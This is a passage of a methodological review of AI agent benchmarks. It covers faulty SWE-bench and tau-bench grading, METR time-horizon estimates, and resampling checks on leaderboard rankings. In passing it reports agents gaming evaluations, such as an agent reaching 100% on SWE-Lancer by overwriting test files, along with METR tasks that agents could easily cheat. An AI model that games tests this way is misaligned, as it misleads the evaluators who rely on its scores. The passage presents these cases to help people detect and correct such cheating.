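When f and g are the same for both agents, the gap between them is multiplied by 1 − f − g, and their order stays the same as long as f + g is less than 1. With f at 10% and g at 20%, a 10-point gap becomes a 7-point gap. If the agents still disagree on 20% of tasks, detecting the smaller gap takes about 310 tasks instead of 150. A task that rejects or accepts every solution costs money to run but can never separate two agents.

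When two agents' scores are close, a few grading errors can decide their order, even if the errors are equally likely to affect either agent. Yu and colleagues added tests to SWE-bench Verified and repaired the program that reads the test output. Amazon's Q Developer agent had led another agent, devlo, by 55.0% to 54.2%. The new checks rejected seven of Amazon's previously passing patches and three of devlo's, leaving both agents at 53.6%. Ten coin tosses split at least that unevenly 34% of the time, so this split is not evidence that the old tests favoured Amazon.

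### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks it audited, a figure often cited in discussions of the benchmark. The audit covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82, which is 16% of the whole benchmark and more than the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated. The tests for the 362 unaudited tasks must accept at least some solutions, since o3 consistently passed them, but they may also accept wrong ones.

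In 49 of the 82 faulty tasks, the tests require details that the issue does not mention. One Pylint task fails any solution without a function called get_annotation, a name that appears only in the human-written fix and its tests. In another 26, the tests check behaviour beyond what the issue describes. For example, a SymPy task describes one fault, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

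Over-strict tests favour models that were trained on the repair, because those models can supply the missing details and others can't. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later version of Django.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Only those tasks were closely reviewed, once by AI agents supervised by a researcher and once by five engineers per task.

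Other groups have audited the same 731 tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a revised version with 642 tasks. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) summarizes a separate revision, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which started from publicly reported problems.

| Audit | Tasks reviewed closely | How the auditors chose them | Tasks found faulty | Share of the benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI | 138 of 500 | o3 did not solve them consistently | 82 | 16% |
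| SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's agents | 286 of 731 | Automatic filter | 200 | 27% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's engineers | 286 of 731 | Automatic filter | 249 | 34% |
| SWE-Bench Pro Verified | 119 of 731 | Public reports of problems | 102 revised | 14% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 731 | All public tasks | 480 repaired or removed | 66% |

The estimates for SWE-Bench Pro range from 14% to 66% because the auditors reviewed different sets of tasks and applied different standards. OpenAI's engineers reviewed only tasks that a filter had flagged, so their figure doesn't measure how many broken tasks the filter missed or how many sound tasks the engineers would also have called broken.

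Models can also pass broken tasks. OpenAI reports a top score of 80.3%, or 587 of the 731 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, which the engineers gave as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

OpenAI now hopes for benchmarks that experienced developers write from scratch. This would avoid tests borrowed from old pull requests, but developers can still leave requirements out of the prompts. *TestJack* (2026) found underspecified prompts in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, whose authors wrote and reviewed the prompts themselves.

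### Re-checking the patches that passed

OpenAI's audit of Verified concentrated on tests that reject correct solutions. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for tests that accept wrong ones. They used a language model to write tests for code that the original tests never ran. The model then wrote plausible but wrong patches, and further tests to catch any that still passed. The stronger tests rejected 19.8% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents on Verified (2,184 of 11,041). The leader's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth, and all 30 agents changed rank.

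Stronger tests can be too strict. A manual check found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required patches to match details of the human repair, and the researchers corrected them. Some remaining tests are debatable. In one Django task, 25 patches failed because they did not convert non-text passwords, such as whole numbers, to text. The researchers' summary of the issue does not mention such passwords, so OpenAI's reviewers might have objected to that test.

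Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) report in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that the stronger tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, and between 10.8% and 23.2% for individual agents. Of the 18 pairs of agents next to each other in the ranking with different scores, 8 changed order.

Deleting the same share of passes at random, as a control, also reversed about 8 of the 18 pairs, with 95% of trials between 4 and 11. The average agent in the top 30 passes about 370 tasks. If each pass has a 17.7% chance of deletion, the agent loses about 65 passes, give or take 7. Agents next to each other in the ranking are typically only one or two passes apart, so their order after the deletions is almost random.

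The eight reversals therefore don't show that the stronger tests found the right order, and the 30 changes of rank in *SWE-ABS* are less striking than they look. But the grading errors are not purely random, since the rejection rate varied between agents by more than chance would explain. The corrected verdicts also cut the group statistically level with the leader from 23 agents to five. Better tests can therefore change which agents belong in the leading group, even if they can't rank adjacent agents.

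### Ungraded runs recorded as failures

Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found an error that consistently lowered one scaffold's scores. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard had run nine models on tau-bench Airline with two scaffolds, Tool-Calling, which was written for this benchmark, and the general-purpose Generalist. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the airline's database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling. A reader could easily have concluded that making an agent general-purpose lowers its accuracy.

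Tau-bench grades a conversation only if the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The Generalist agent often sent a closing message and quit before either happened, so the grader never ran and the software recorded a zero. Only 51% of its runs reached the grader, compared with 98% for the Tool-Calling agent.

Liu discovered this from the published archives without running any agent. Tau-bench grades a run by replaying the reference solution in the agent's own environment, which adds the solution's steps to the recorded list of the agent's actions. Liu compared that list with the tool calls in the raw logs, and extra steps in the list meant that the grader had run. For the ungraded runs, Liu replayed the agent's actions and applied the benchmark's usual grading rule. Liu also reran the grader on the 1,951 runs it had already graded and reproduced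 every recorded result.

With all runs graded, Generalist's pass rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the 13-point gap became a tie. But Generalist still trailed with seven of the nine models, down from eight.

Most of the 13-point gain came from tasks where the correct outcome is an unchanged database, which tau-bench passes even if the agent does nothing. On tasks that require a change, the pass rate rose only from 28% to 33%, though the agent had made the required change in each of the 23 runs that now passed. The correction applies the same rule to both scaffolds, but much of the gain is weak evidence of skill.

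An ungraded run is missing data, since it could have been either a pass or a fail. With 30% of runs recorded as passes and 49% ungraded, Generalist's pass rate could have been anywhere from 30% to 79%. Excluding the ungraded runs gives 30/51, or about 59%, which is far above the 43% that Liu found, because the runs that reached the grader were not a random sample.

The maintainers confirmed the error within five weeks and added a warning to the leaderboard, but they have not changed the archived results. Srinivasan and Menzies used results from this leaderboard, as did Ndzomga, so their figures for tau-bench Airline probably count many ungraded runs as failures. Liu also found that the leaderboard had counted some model calls twice. The reported cost was exactly double the true cost in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46, so some of the costs other studies took from the leaderboard are too high.

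### Four checks before trusting a ranking

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, offer a systematic way to look for such problems, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It has three parts:

- **Task validity:** an agent can solve the task if, and only if, it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure.
- **Outcome validity:** a pass means that the agent really completed the task.
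- **Reporting:** the developers disclose known flaws, estimate their effect and give statistical uncertainty.

Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in reporting. Applying the whole checklist takes a lot of work, and it mostly concerns benchmark developers. A reader deciding whether to trust a ranking can start with four checks, in this order.

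The tester calculates the graded share, the percentage of each agent's runs that reached the grader. This check comes first because it takes only a few lines of code and every later check assumes that the verdicts exist. Liu recommends publishing the graded share next to every score. If it is clearly below 100% for any agent, the missing runs need grading before the agents are compared.

**Reference solutions.** If a task's reference solution fails, the environment or the grader is broken. Changes to live websites had broken 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks, and Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points. A reference solution can't reveal tests that are too narrow, because the tests were often written to fit it. For instance, the human repair passes the Pylint task's overly narrow tests. Finding such tests takes a second solution by someone who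 has seen only the instructions.

An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the tasks on tau-bench Airline, more than an agent based on GPT-4o, when it should fail them all. The tasks it passes involve requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the database should stay unchanged. A better grader would also require evidence that the agent had looked up the booking and explained the refusal.

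**Log reading.** Some false passes can be found only by reading the log of what the agent did. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% by overwriting the test files. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, recommend deciding what to look for, making sure that the logs are complete, and writing a rubric for labelling them. They then recommend having people check the labels on logs not used to write the rubric, and finally comparing how often the behaviour occurs in passed and failed runs, because cheating that occurs only in failed runs does not inflate the score.

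When comparing two agents, it makes sense to start with the tasks that only one of them passed and to read both agents' logs, ideally without knowing which agent passed. The logs also need to show who took each action. Liu found the grader's steps in 68% of 2,334 tau-bench Airline records. In 58 of those records, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed the complete reference solution.

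To compare two agents, a tester needs verdicts from the same version of the grader and the same version of the tasks. Regrading old runs can achieve this, but it can also introduce new errors. Liu examined new versions of tau²-bench, the successor to tau-bench, and found that an announced correction to the banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. On the telecom tasks, the new software rebuilt the environment for four sets of runs without the customer's tools. Their scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the software still printed a result with no sign of a problem. A tester who regrades runs should therefore list every verdict that changed and read some of the logs behind those changes.

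### Removing faulty tasks after seeing the results

Removing the faulty tasks found in an audit and recalculating the scores can bias a comparison, even if every removed task really is faulty. Suppose agents A and B each pass 50 of 100 tasks. On ten tasks the grader wrongly fails A and passes B, and on another ten it wrongly fails B and passes A. An auditor who examines only A's failures will remove the ten tasks that were unfair to A and keep the ten that were unfair to B. A then scores 50 out of 90 (55.6%) and B scores 40 out of 90 (44.4%), which gives A an 11-point lead even though the two were tied before the audit.

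OpenAI's audit of Verified examined only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so removing the 82 faulty ones would probably help o3 and similar models more than models with different weaknesses. An audit of failures also finds few false passes, so removing the tasks it flags tends to raise scores.

Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 agents on tau-bench Airline and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. They first developed a rubric from tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Language models then judged the logs without seeing the verdicts, and the researchers checked each task by hand. Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 (the chance that five runs of a task all succeed) from 20.8% to 40.0%. The researchers describe this increase as capability that the benchmark had hidden.

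The average rose from 20.8% on all 50 tasks to 40.0% on the 25 that remain, so it must have been 1.6% on the 25 removed tasks. Removing any 25 tasks with results that low would have raised the average by the same amount, whether the tasks were faulty or just hard. The manual checks are good evidence that the tasks were faulty, but the higher score doesn't add to that evidence or show how the agents would do on repaired versions. An auditor who treats failure by stronger agents as a warning sign also has to know already which agents are stronger, which is usually what the benchmark is supposed to establish.

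The best protection is to set the criteria for a faulty task before seeing any results and apply them to every task. If that is too much work, auditors can also review a random sample of the unflagged tasks. For example, OpenAI's filter left 445 SWE-Bench Pro tasks unflagged. If auditors closely reviewed 50 of these, chosen at random, and found no faults, they could be 95% confident that at most about 6% of the 445, or roughly 26 tasks, were faulty.

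Repairing a task is usually better than removing it, because removal also changes the mix of tasks. If the repair changes only the tests, evaluators can regrade saved solutions, but if it changes the instructions, they must run the agents again. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that leaderboards should publish their audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset. Readers can then see whether a ranking depends on the removals. If an agent leads only after the removals, its lead may come from the auditor's choice of tasks, and testing on new tasks would be the best way to find out.

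## Estimating an ability level from an uneven set of tasks

A pass rate depends on how many easy and hard tasks a benchmark contains, so scores from two different task lists are hard to compare. An alternative is to report the difficulty level at which an agent fails half the tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that this time strongly predicts whether a model succeeds.

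An agent's 50% time horizon is the human task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. It is not the time the agent spends working, which is usually much shorter. Adding many short tasks to the suite would in principle raise an agent's pass rate without changing its horizon, but the horizons of the strongest agents depend on a small number of long tasks.

### How METR calculates a horizon

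The tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody succeeded or nobody tried, it uses an estimate. Barry (2026), in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, sets out the rest of the calculation. Each agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to that agent's results:

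p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This resembles item response theory, with human time in place of an estimated difficulty. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is half the 50% horizon when β is 2.

METR chooses the h and β that maximize

Σ w ( S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p) )

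where S is the share of runs that passed a task and w is the task's weight. The suite groups similar tasks into about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks, and w is 1 divided by the square root of the family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The confidence interval comes from a bootstrap with three levels:

1. Draw task families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the suite.
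2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks in the same way.
3. For each drawn task, draw from its recorded runs.
4. Recalculate the weights, fit the curve again and record the horizon.
5. Repeat many times and take the middle 95% of the horizons.

The interval covers the choice of tasks as well as luck within runs. That choice matters a great deal, even among tasks of similar length. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to its time horizon. It always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

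### Changing two results in a toy data set

Suppose an agent attempts 30 unrelated tasks once each and fails the two longest. The table shows its results and fitted pass rates, then the same figures if it had passed those two tasks.

| Human time | Tasks | Passes | Fitted pass rate | Passes after the change | New fitted pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 6 | 6 | 99% | 6 | 96% |
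| 30 minutes | 6 | 6 | 97% | 6 | 93% |
| 1 hour | 6 | 5 | 90% | 5 | 87% |
| 2 hours | 6 | 4 | 69% | 4 | 79% |
| 4 hours | 4 | 2 | 36% | 2 | 66% |
| 8 hours | 2 | 0 | 12% | 2 | 51% |

The two extra passes raise the overall pass rate only from 77% to 83%, but they raise the 50% horizon from 3.0 hours to 8.4. The 80% horizon rises only slightly, from 1.5 hours to 1.8.

If the steepness is fixed, tasks near the 50% point affect the horizon estimate most, as in item response theory. In the first fit, the ten two- and four-hour tasks supply about 69% of the information about the horizon, and the six 15-minute tasks supply about 1%. But METR's model also estimates the steepness, and surprising results far from the 50% point can change it a lot. In this example, the two extra passes lower the steepness, β, from 2.0 to 0.9. If β had stayed at 2.0, they would have raised the horizon only to 4.2 hours.

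More long tasks would make the estimate steadier. If the set had ten eight-hour tasks and the agent failed them all, its estimated horizon would be 2.6 hours, and passing two of them would raise it only to 3.4 hours.

The uncertainty also grows as the horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks. In the toy example, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of 1.6 to 5.5 hours before the change and about 1 hour to more than 60 hours after it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a similarly wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the specific number literally.

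A few real tasks had a large effect on that estimate. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and when Barry left them out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, five of which are in METR's suite. On four of those five, Opus 4.5 passed 0% to 50% of its runs and Opus 4.6 passed 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the drop just shows how much a few tasks can change an estimate.

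### From 170 tasks to 228

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

The additional long tasks narrowed the intervals for strong models. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. However, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, compared with 6 of the 14 in version 1.0. The other lengths are estimates, but the bootstrap treats every length as exact, so the narrower intervals still leave out the error in the long tasks' lengths.

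The new suite also changed the apparent speed of progress. The yearly growth in the table follows from METR's doubling times.

| Models | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, 1.0 | Growth per year, 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6 times | 6.9 times |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10 times | 17 times |

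The difference is hard to see in the first row because METR reused the version 1.0 estimates for the oldest models instead of testing them again. The trend from 2023 onwards became steeper because older models' horizons fell and newer models' horizons rose. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 57% and 35%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%.

METR describes the trend as "somewhat sensitive to task composition". It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the suite "without having a rigid selection criteria". The new doubling time for models since 2023 lies inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. This is weak evidence that the change is noise, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites share most of theirs. METR also switched evaluation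 software, but says this explains only a small part of the changes in horizons.

Part of the increase in METR's estimated rate of progress came from measuring largely the same models with different tasks. Some readers still treated the revision as news about AI. *METR Time Horizons*, an outside reader's post, says the most relevant part of the update is that METR now estimates much faster progress.

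Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, suggests that the acceleration since 2024 could be an artefact of measurement because existing models influence which benchmarks people build. A second index of AI capability also shows the acceleration, but both could be misleading if newer tasks are easier for AI than older tasks that take humans equally long. METR does design tasks with models in mind. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of its original paper, writes in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that METR mostly makes tasks that models cannot yet do but may manage within one or two years.

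### How much the modelling choices matter

Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a regularization penalty on β², which made every curve a little too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task, as in the toy example. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them, and these failures flatten the fitted curve. When Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the new results were strictly better.

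| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A different sample of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | Also in the published intervals |
| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Correcting for noisy human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the strongest models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% | Perhaps 20% higher, but anywhere from 0% to 50% |
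| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower | Smaller effect |

Human times are quite noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimated lengths are within a factor of 4. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably too high on average, another case of the winner's curse. To estimate the effect, Barry added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to no noise. The results are rough because they depend heavily on that extrapolation.

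Barry concludes that reasonable alternatives mostly lower recent 50% horizons but keep them within the published intervals. But the effects of these choices can add up. With only private tasks and a correction for noise, the standard logistic model gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, at the very bottom of the interval Cotra reports.

### Sparse tasks and uneven difficulty

Critics had already objected to the small number of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes, even though the model passed almost 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours. The model had failed everything between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve. That range contained only six samples, mostly from cybersecurity contests, so a weakness in one subject could look like an inability to complete longer tasks.

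Kwa largely agrees that individual horizon estimates are imprecise. At the time, METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, and he writes that he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. But he defends the long-run trend. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so a twofold error at one end has little effect on a doubling time fitted over several years. He also accepts that the shortage of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem.

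Another objection is that tasks that take humans the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. This matters especially for the 80% horizon. An agent might find most one-hour tasks trivial and a quarter of them impossible. It would then succeed on at most 75% of one-hour tasks and fall short of a one-hour 80% horizon, however reliable it is on a typical task. A statistical model that estimates each task's difficulty separately therefore has to average over this variation before calculating the horizon.

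Barry told a critic who had done this averaging that it was correct, but his own model gave 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent leading models. He suspected that the critic's model had estimated a larger difference between how long tasks take humans and how hard they are for AI. They still disagreed about how much difficulty varies, which is hard to settle with so few long tasks.

*Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* argues that human completion time is probably not enough to explain difficulty and is getting harder to measure as tasks lengthen. The post recommends tracking several features of each task, including the combined cost of human and AI work needed to complete it.

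### Why comparisons can be more precise than single horizons

Two models' intervals can overlap widely even when there is good evidence that one model is better. METR tests the models on nearly the same tasks, so part of the error cancels out of the ratio between their horizons, as in any paired comparison.

Suppose each model's interval extends a factor of 2 either side of its horizon. On a logarithmic scale, the standard error s is then about 0.51 doublings. If the errors of the two estimates have correlation r,

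SE of the difference = s √( 2(1 − r) )

If the errors in two models' estimated horizons are independent, one horizon has to be about 2.7 times the other for the difference to be significant, but a ratio of about 1.6 is enough if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. METR fits and resamples each model separately, so the correlation cannot be calculated from its published intervals. An analyst with the task results can estimate the uncertainty in the ratio by repeatedly drawing a bootstrap sample of tasks, fitting both models to that sample, and recording the ratio of their horizons.

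Kwa says that the error bars for comparisons between models are only "a bit smaller", and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Pairing probably helps least when two models are far apart, because different tasks are then informative about each model, but a gap that large may be clear without pairing.

Some errors in human times cancel out when horizons are compared. If every task takes people half as long as METR estimates, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the ratios between horizons and the doubling time are still correct. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a systematic error as large as the typical variation between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out because people often failed for unrelated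 reasons, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

An error that grows with task length would not cancel out across models. If METR overestimates the length of its longest tasks, its time horizons will be too high for recent models but about right for older ones, and progress will appear to accelerate. ErnestScribbler could not test a related possibility, that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, because METR has not released the necessary data.

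### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model offers a more general way to use an uneven set of tasks. It estimates an average for each group of tasks, but also estimates how much groups usually differ, and moves the averages of small groups towards the overall average. The weight on a group's own result is

weight = V / ( V + N/k )

where V is the variance of true pass rates between groups, N is the variance of a single result within a group, and k is the number of tasks in the group.

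For example, suppose an agent passes 60% of a benchmark's tasks but only two of seven, or 29%, from one repository. If true pass rates typically differ by 10 points between repositories, V is 0.01 and N is about 0.24, so the repository's own result gets a weight of 23% and its estimated pass rate is 53%. With 70 tasks from that repository and the same 29% result, the weight would be 74% and the estimate 37%.

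The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES software fits hierarchical models to evaluation results, and NIST's 2026 work on benchmark and generalized accuracy uses a closely related type of model. These models can include effects for agents, tasks and subjects at once. But, as with the other methods for clustered tasks, two repositories are too few to estimate V.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, applied this approach to METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. In their main model,

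ln( p / (1 − p) ) = ability − β × difficulty

difficulty = f(log human time) + family effect + task effect

All the AI models share the same β, and f is a flexible curve that can only rise. The family effect captures what similar tasks have in common, while the task effect allows two tasks of equal length to differ. The statistical model also allows repeated runs of one task to give similar results. If the runs were independent and pass rates depended only on the agent and the task's length, about 60% of sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all failures, but the actual share was 83%.

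The fitted curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their statistical model on task families they had not used to fit it. It predicted better than a logistic model with one shared steepness on all twelve measures they tried, though most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models, the two approaches gave nearly the same curves. In Barry's tests on unseen families, the shared-steepness model had outperformed METR's usual version, which fits a separate steepness for each agent. Sharing information between agents is a sensible improvement, but no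 statistical model can make up for a lack of long tasks.

### Beyond the tasks tested

The longest tasks in version 1.1 of METR's suite take people at most 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that the suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. An estimated horizon beyond the longest task depends entirely on the assumed curve.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November update, which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. In version 1.1, the doubling time was 89 days for models since 2024. The two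 figures come from different tasks and models, so the difference is not evidence that progress has slowed.

The update also tested work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on tasks that a program can grade is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will do on tasks that require judgement.

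*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a way to avoid timing people on new tasks. It estimates difficulty from which models pass each task, then converts difficulty into human time using tasks of known length, for which difficulty is roughly linear in the logarithm of time. This could fill gaps within the tested range. Beyond that range, the method assumes that the linear relationship continues. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it must, and confirming it would require measurements of longer tasks.

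A similar problem arises when benchmark results are applied to work outside the benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published for their internal work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam concludes that such charts badly mislead people about what AI can do. The comparison is a strong reason not to apply METR's numbers to everyday research, but it does not show that they are wrong for METR's own tasks, which are self-contained and have clear goals. Naam obtained the METR figures by converting scores on another capability index, so errors in that conversion may explain part of the gap.

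For very long tasks, the meaning of a horizon is unclear. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or do the whole job alone. Results from the suite he describes cannot distinguish the two, because every task in it is self-contained, while people normally work with others on three-year projects.

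## Estimating whether a conclusion would survive another test set

Few readers of a benchmark result can afford to rerun it. But if the publisher has released the result of every task, they can estimate from those results how easily the conclusion would change. Suppose agent A leads agent B by three tasks out of 50, or 6 percentage points, and the two usually disagree on 25% of tasks. By the paired formula, the gap has a standard error of 7.0 points.

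### Five checks on existing results

The first check concerns chance, and the later ones increasingly concern the mix of tasks:

1. Resample the tasks. Draw 50 at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and recalculate the gap. Several thousand repetitions show how often the lead disappears by luck of the draw.
2. Resample whole clusters, such as repositories. If the lead now disappears more often, it depends on a few clusters.
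3. Split the set in half at random, pick the winner on one half and score it on the other. This shows how much luck inflated the winner's score, and whether the ranking repeats on separate tasks.
4. Leave out one repository or subject at a time. This exposes a lead that comes from a single group.
5. Reweight the groups. This shows how far the mix would have to change before the other agent leads.

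In the example, B leads in about 20% of ordinary resamples, which estimates the chance that B would lead on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. The result of a second short test is harder to predict because its tasks are also a random sample. To simulate a second test of n₂ tasks, someone with results on n₁ tasks should draw only n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) tasks per resample. If both tests have 50 tasks, each resample has 25, and B leads in about 27% of them.

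Resampling repositories instead of tasks does not always change an estimate much. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how far luck inflates the top score on SWE-bench Verified. They got 1.12 points when they drew tasks freely, 1.20 when they kept each repository's share roughly fixed, and 1.16 when they drew whole repositories. The 1.16 is imprecise because the benchmark has only twelve repositories and nearly half its tasks come from Django.

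If the 50 tasks in the example were randomly split in half, different agents would lead in the two halves about 39% of the time. Published reliability figures often look far better because they cover agents of very different ability. KR-20 is a standard measure that roughly averages over all possible splits, with 1 meaning perfect consistency. In Liu and colleagues' data for SWE-bench Verified, it is 0.994 across all 134 submissions and 0.722 across the top twenty, but only 0.475 across the top ten, which is the figure a buyer choosing among those ten needs.

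*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports several such checks on 25 ranked entries. Splitting the tasks gave a reliability of 0.98. But the ranking on held-out tasks had a Kendall's tau of 0.87 with the public ranking, so roughly 20 of the 300 pairs of entries changed order. When the researchers compared each pair only on tasks that both could solve alone, six pairs changed order.

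The effect of leaving out a group of tasks should be compared with the effect of leaving out the same number at random. If A's three-task lead over B comes from being ahead by five tasks on Django and behind by two elsewhere, removing Django puts B ahead. But if Django supplies 23 of the 50 tasks, removing 23 tasks at random would also put B ahead about 18% of the time. The reversal is therefore a reason to look more closely at Django, but only weak evidence that A's strength is limited to it.

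Reweighting is most useful for finding the task mix at which the conclusion reverses, such as the 55% Django share in the earlier example of a reversal not caused by chance. Readers can then judge whether their own work is near that mix.

### What the checks cannot reveal

None of the five checks can show how agents would do on types of task that the test set doesn't contain. The only way to find out is to test agents on those types. For example, resampling or reweighting Django and Sphinx tasks can't show how agents would do on Java programs.

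Models can rank very differently on other tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports an average correlation of only 0.46 between models' rankings on pairs of benchmarks. Rankings on SWE-bench Verified Mini agree fairly well with those on CORE-Bench (0.77) but hardly at all with those on USACO (0.09), although Mini and USACO both test programming. Noise from short task lists lowers these correlations, so part of the disagreement is due to chance.

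*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with 53 language models on 56 benchmarks of single questions. Rankings on tests of the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. When models were ranked by accuracy on BBQ, a test meant to measure social bias, the ranking was closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. Resampling BBQ's questions could not have revealed this, because it requires a comparison with other benchmarks.

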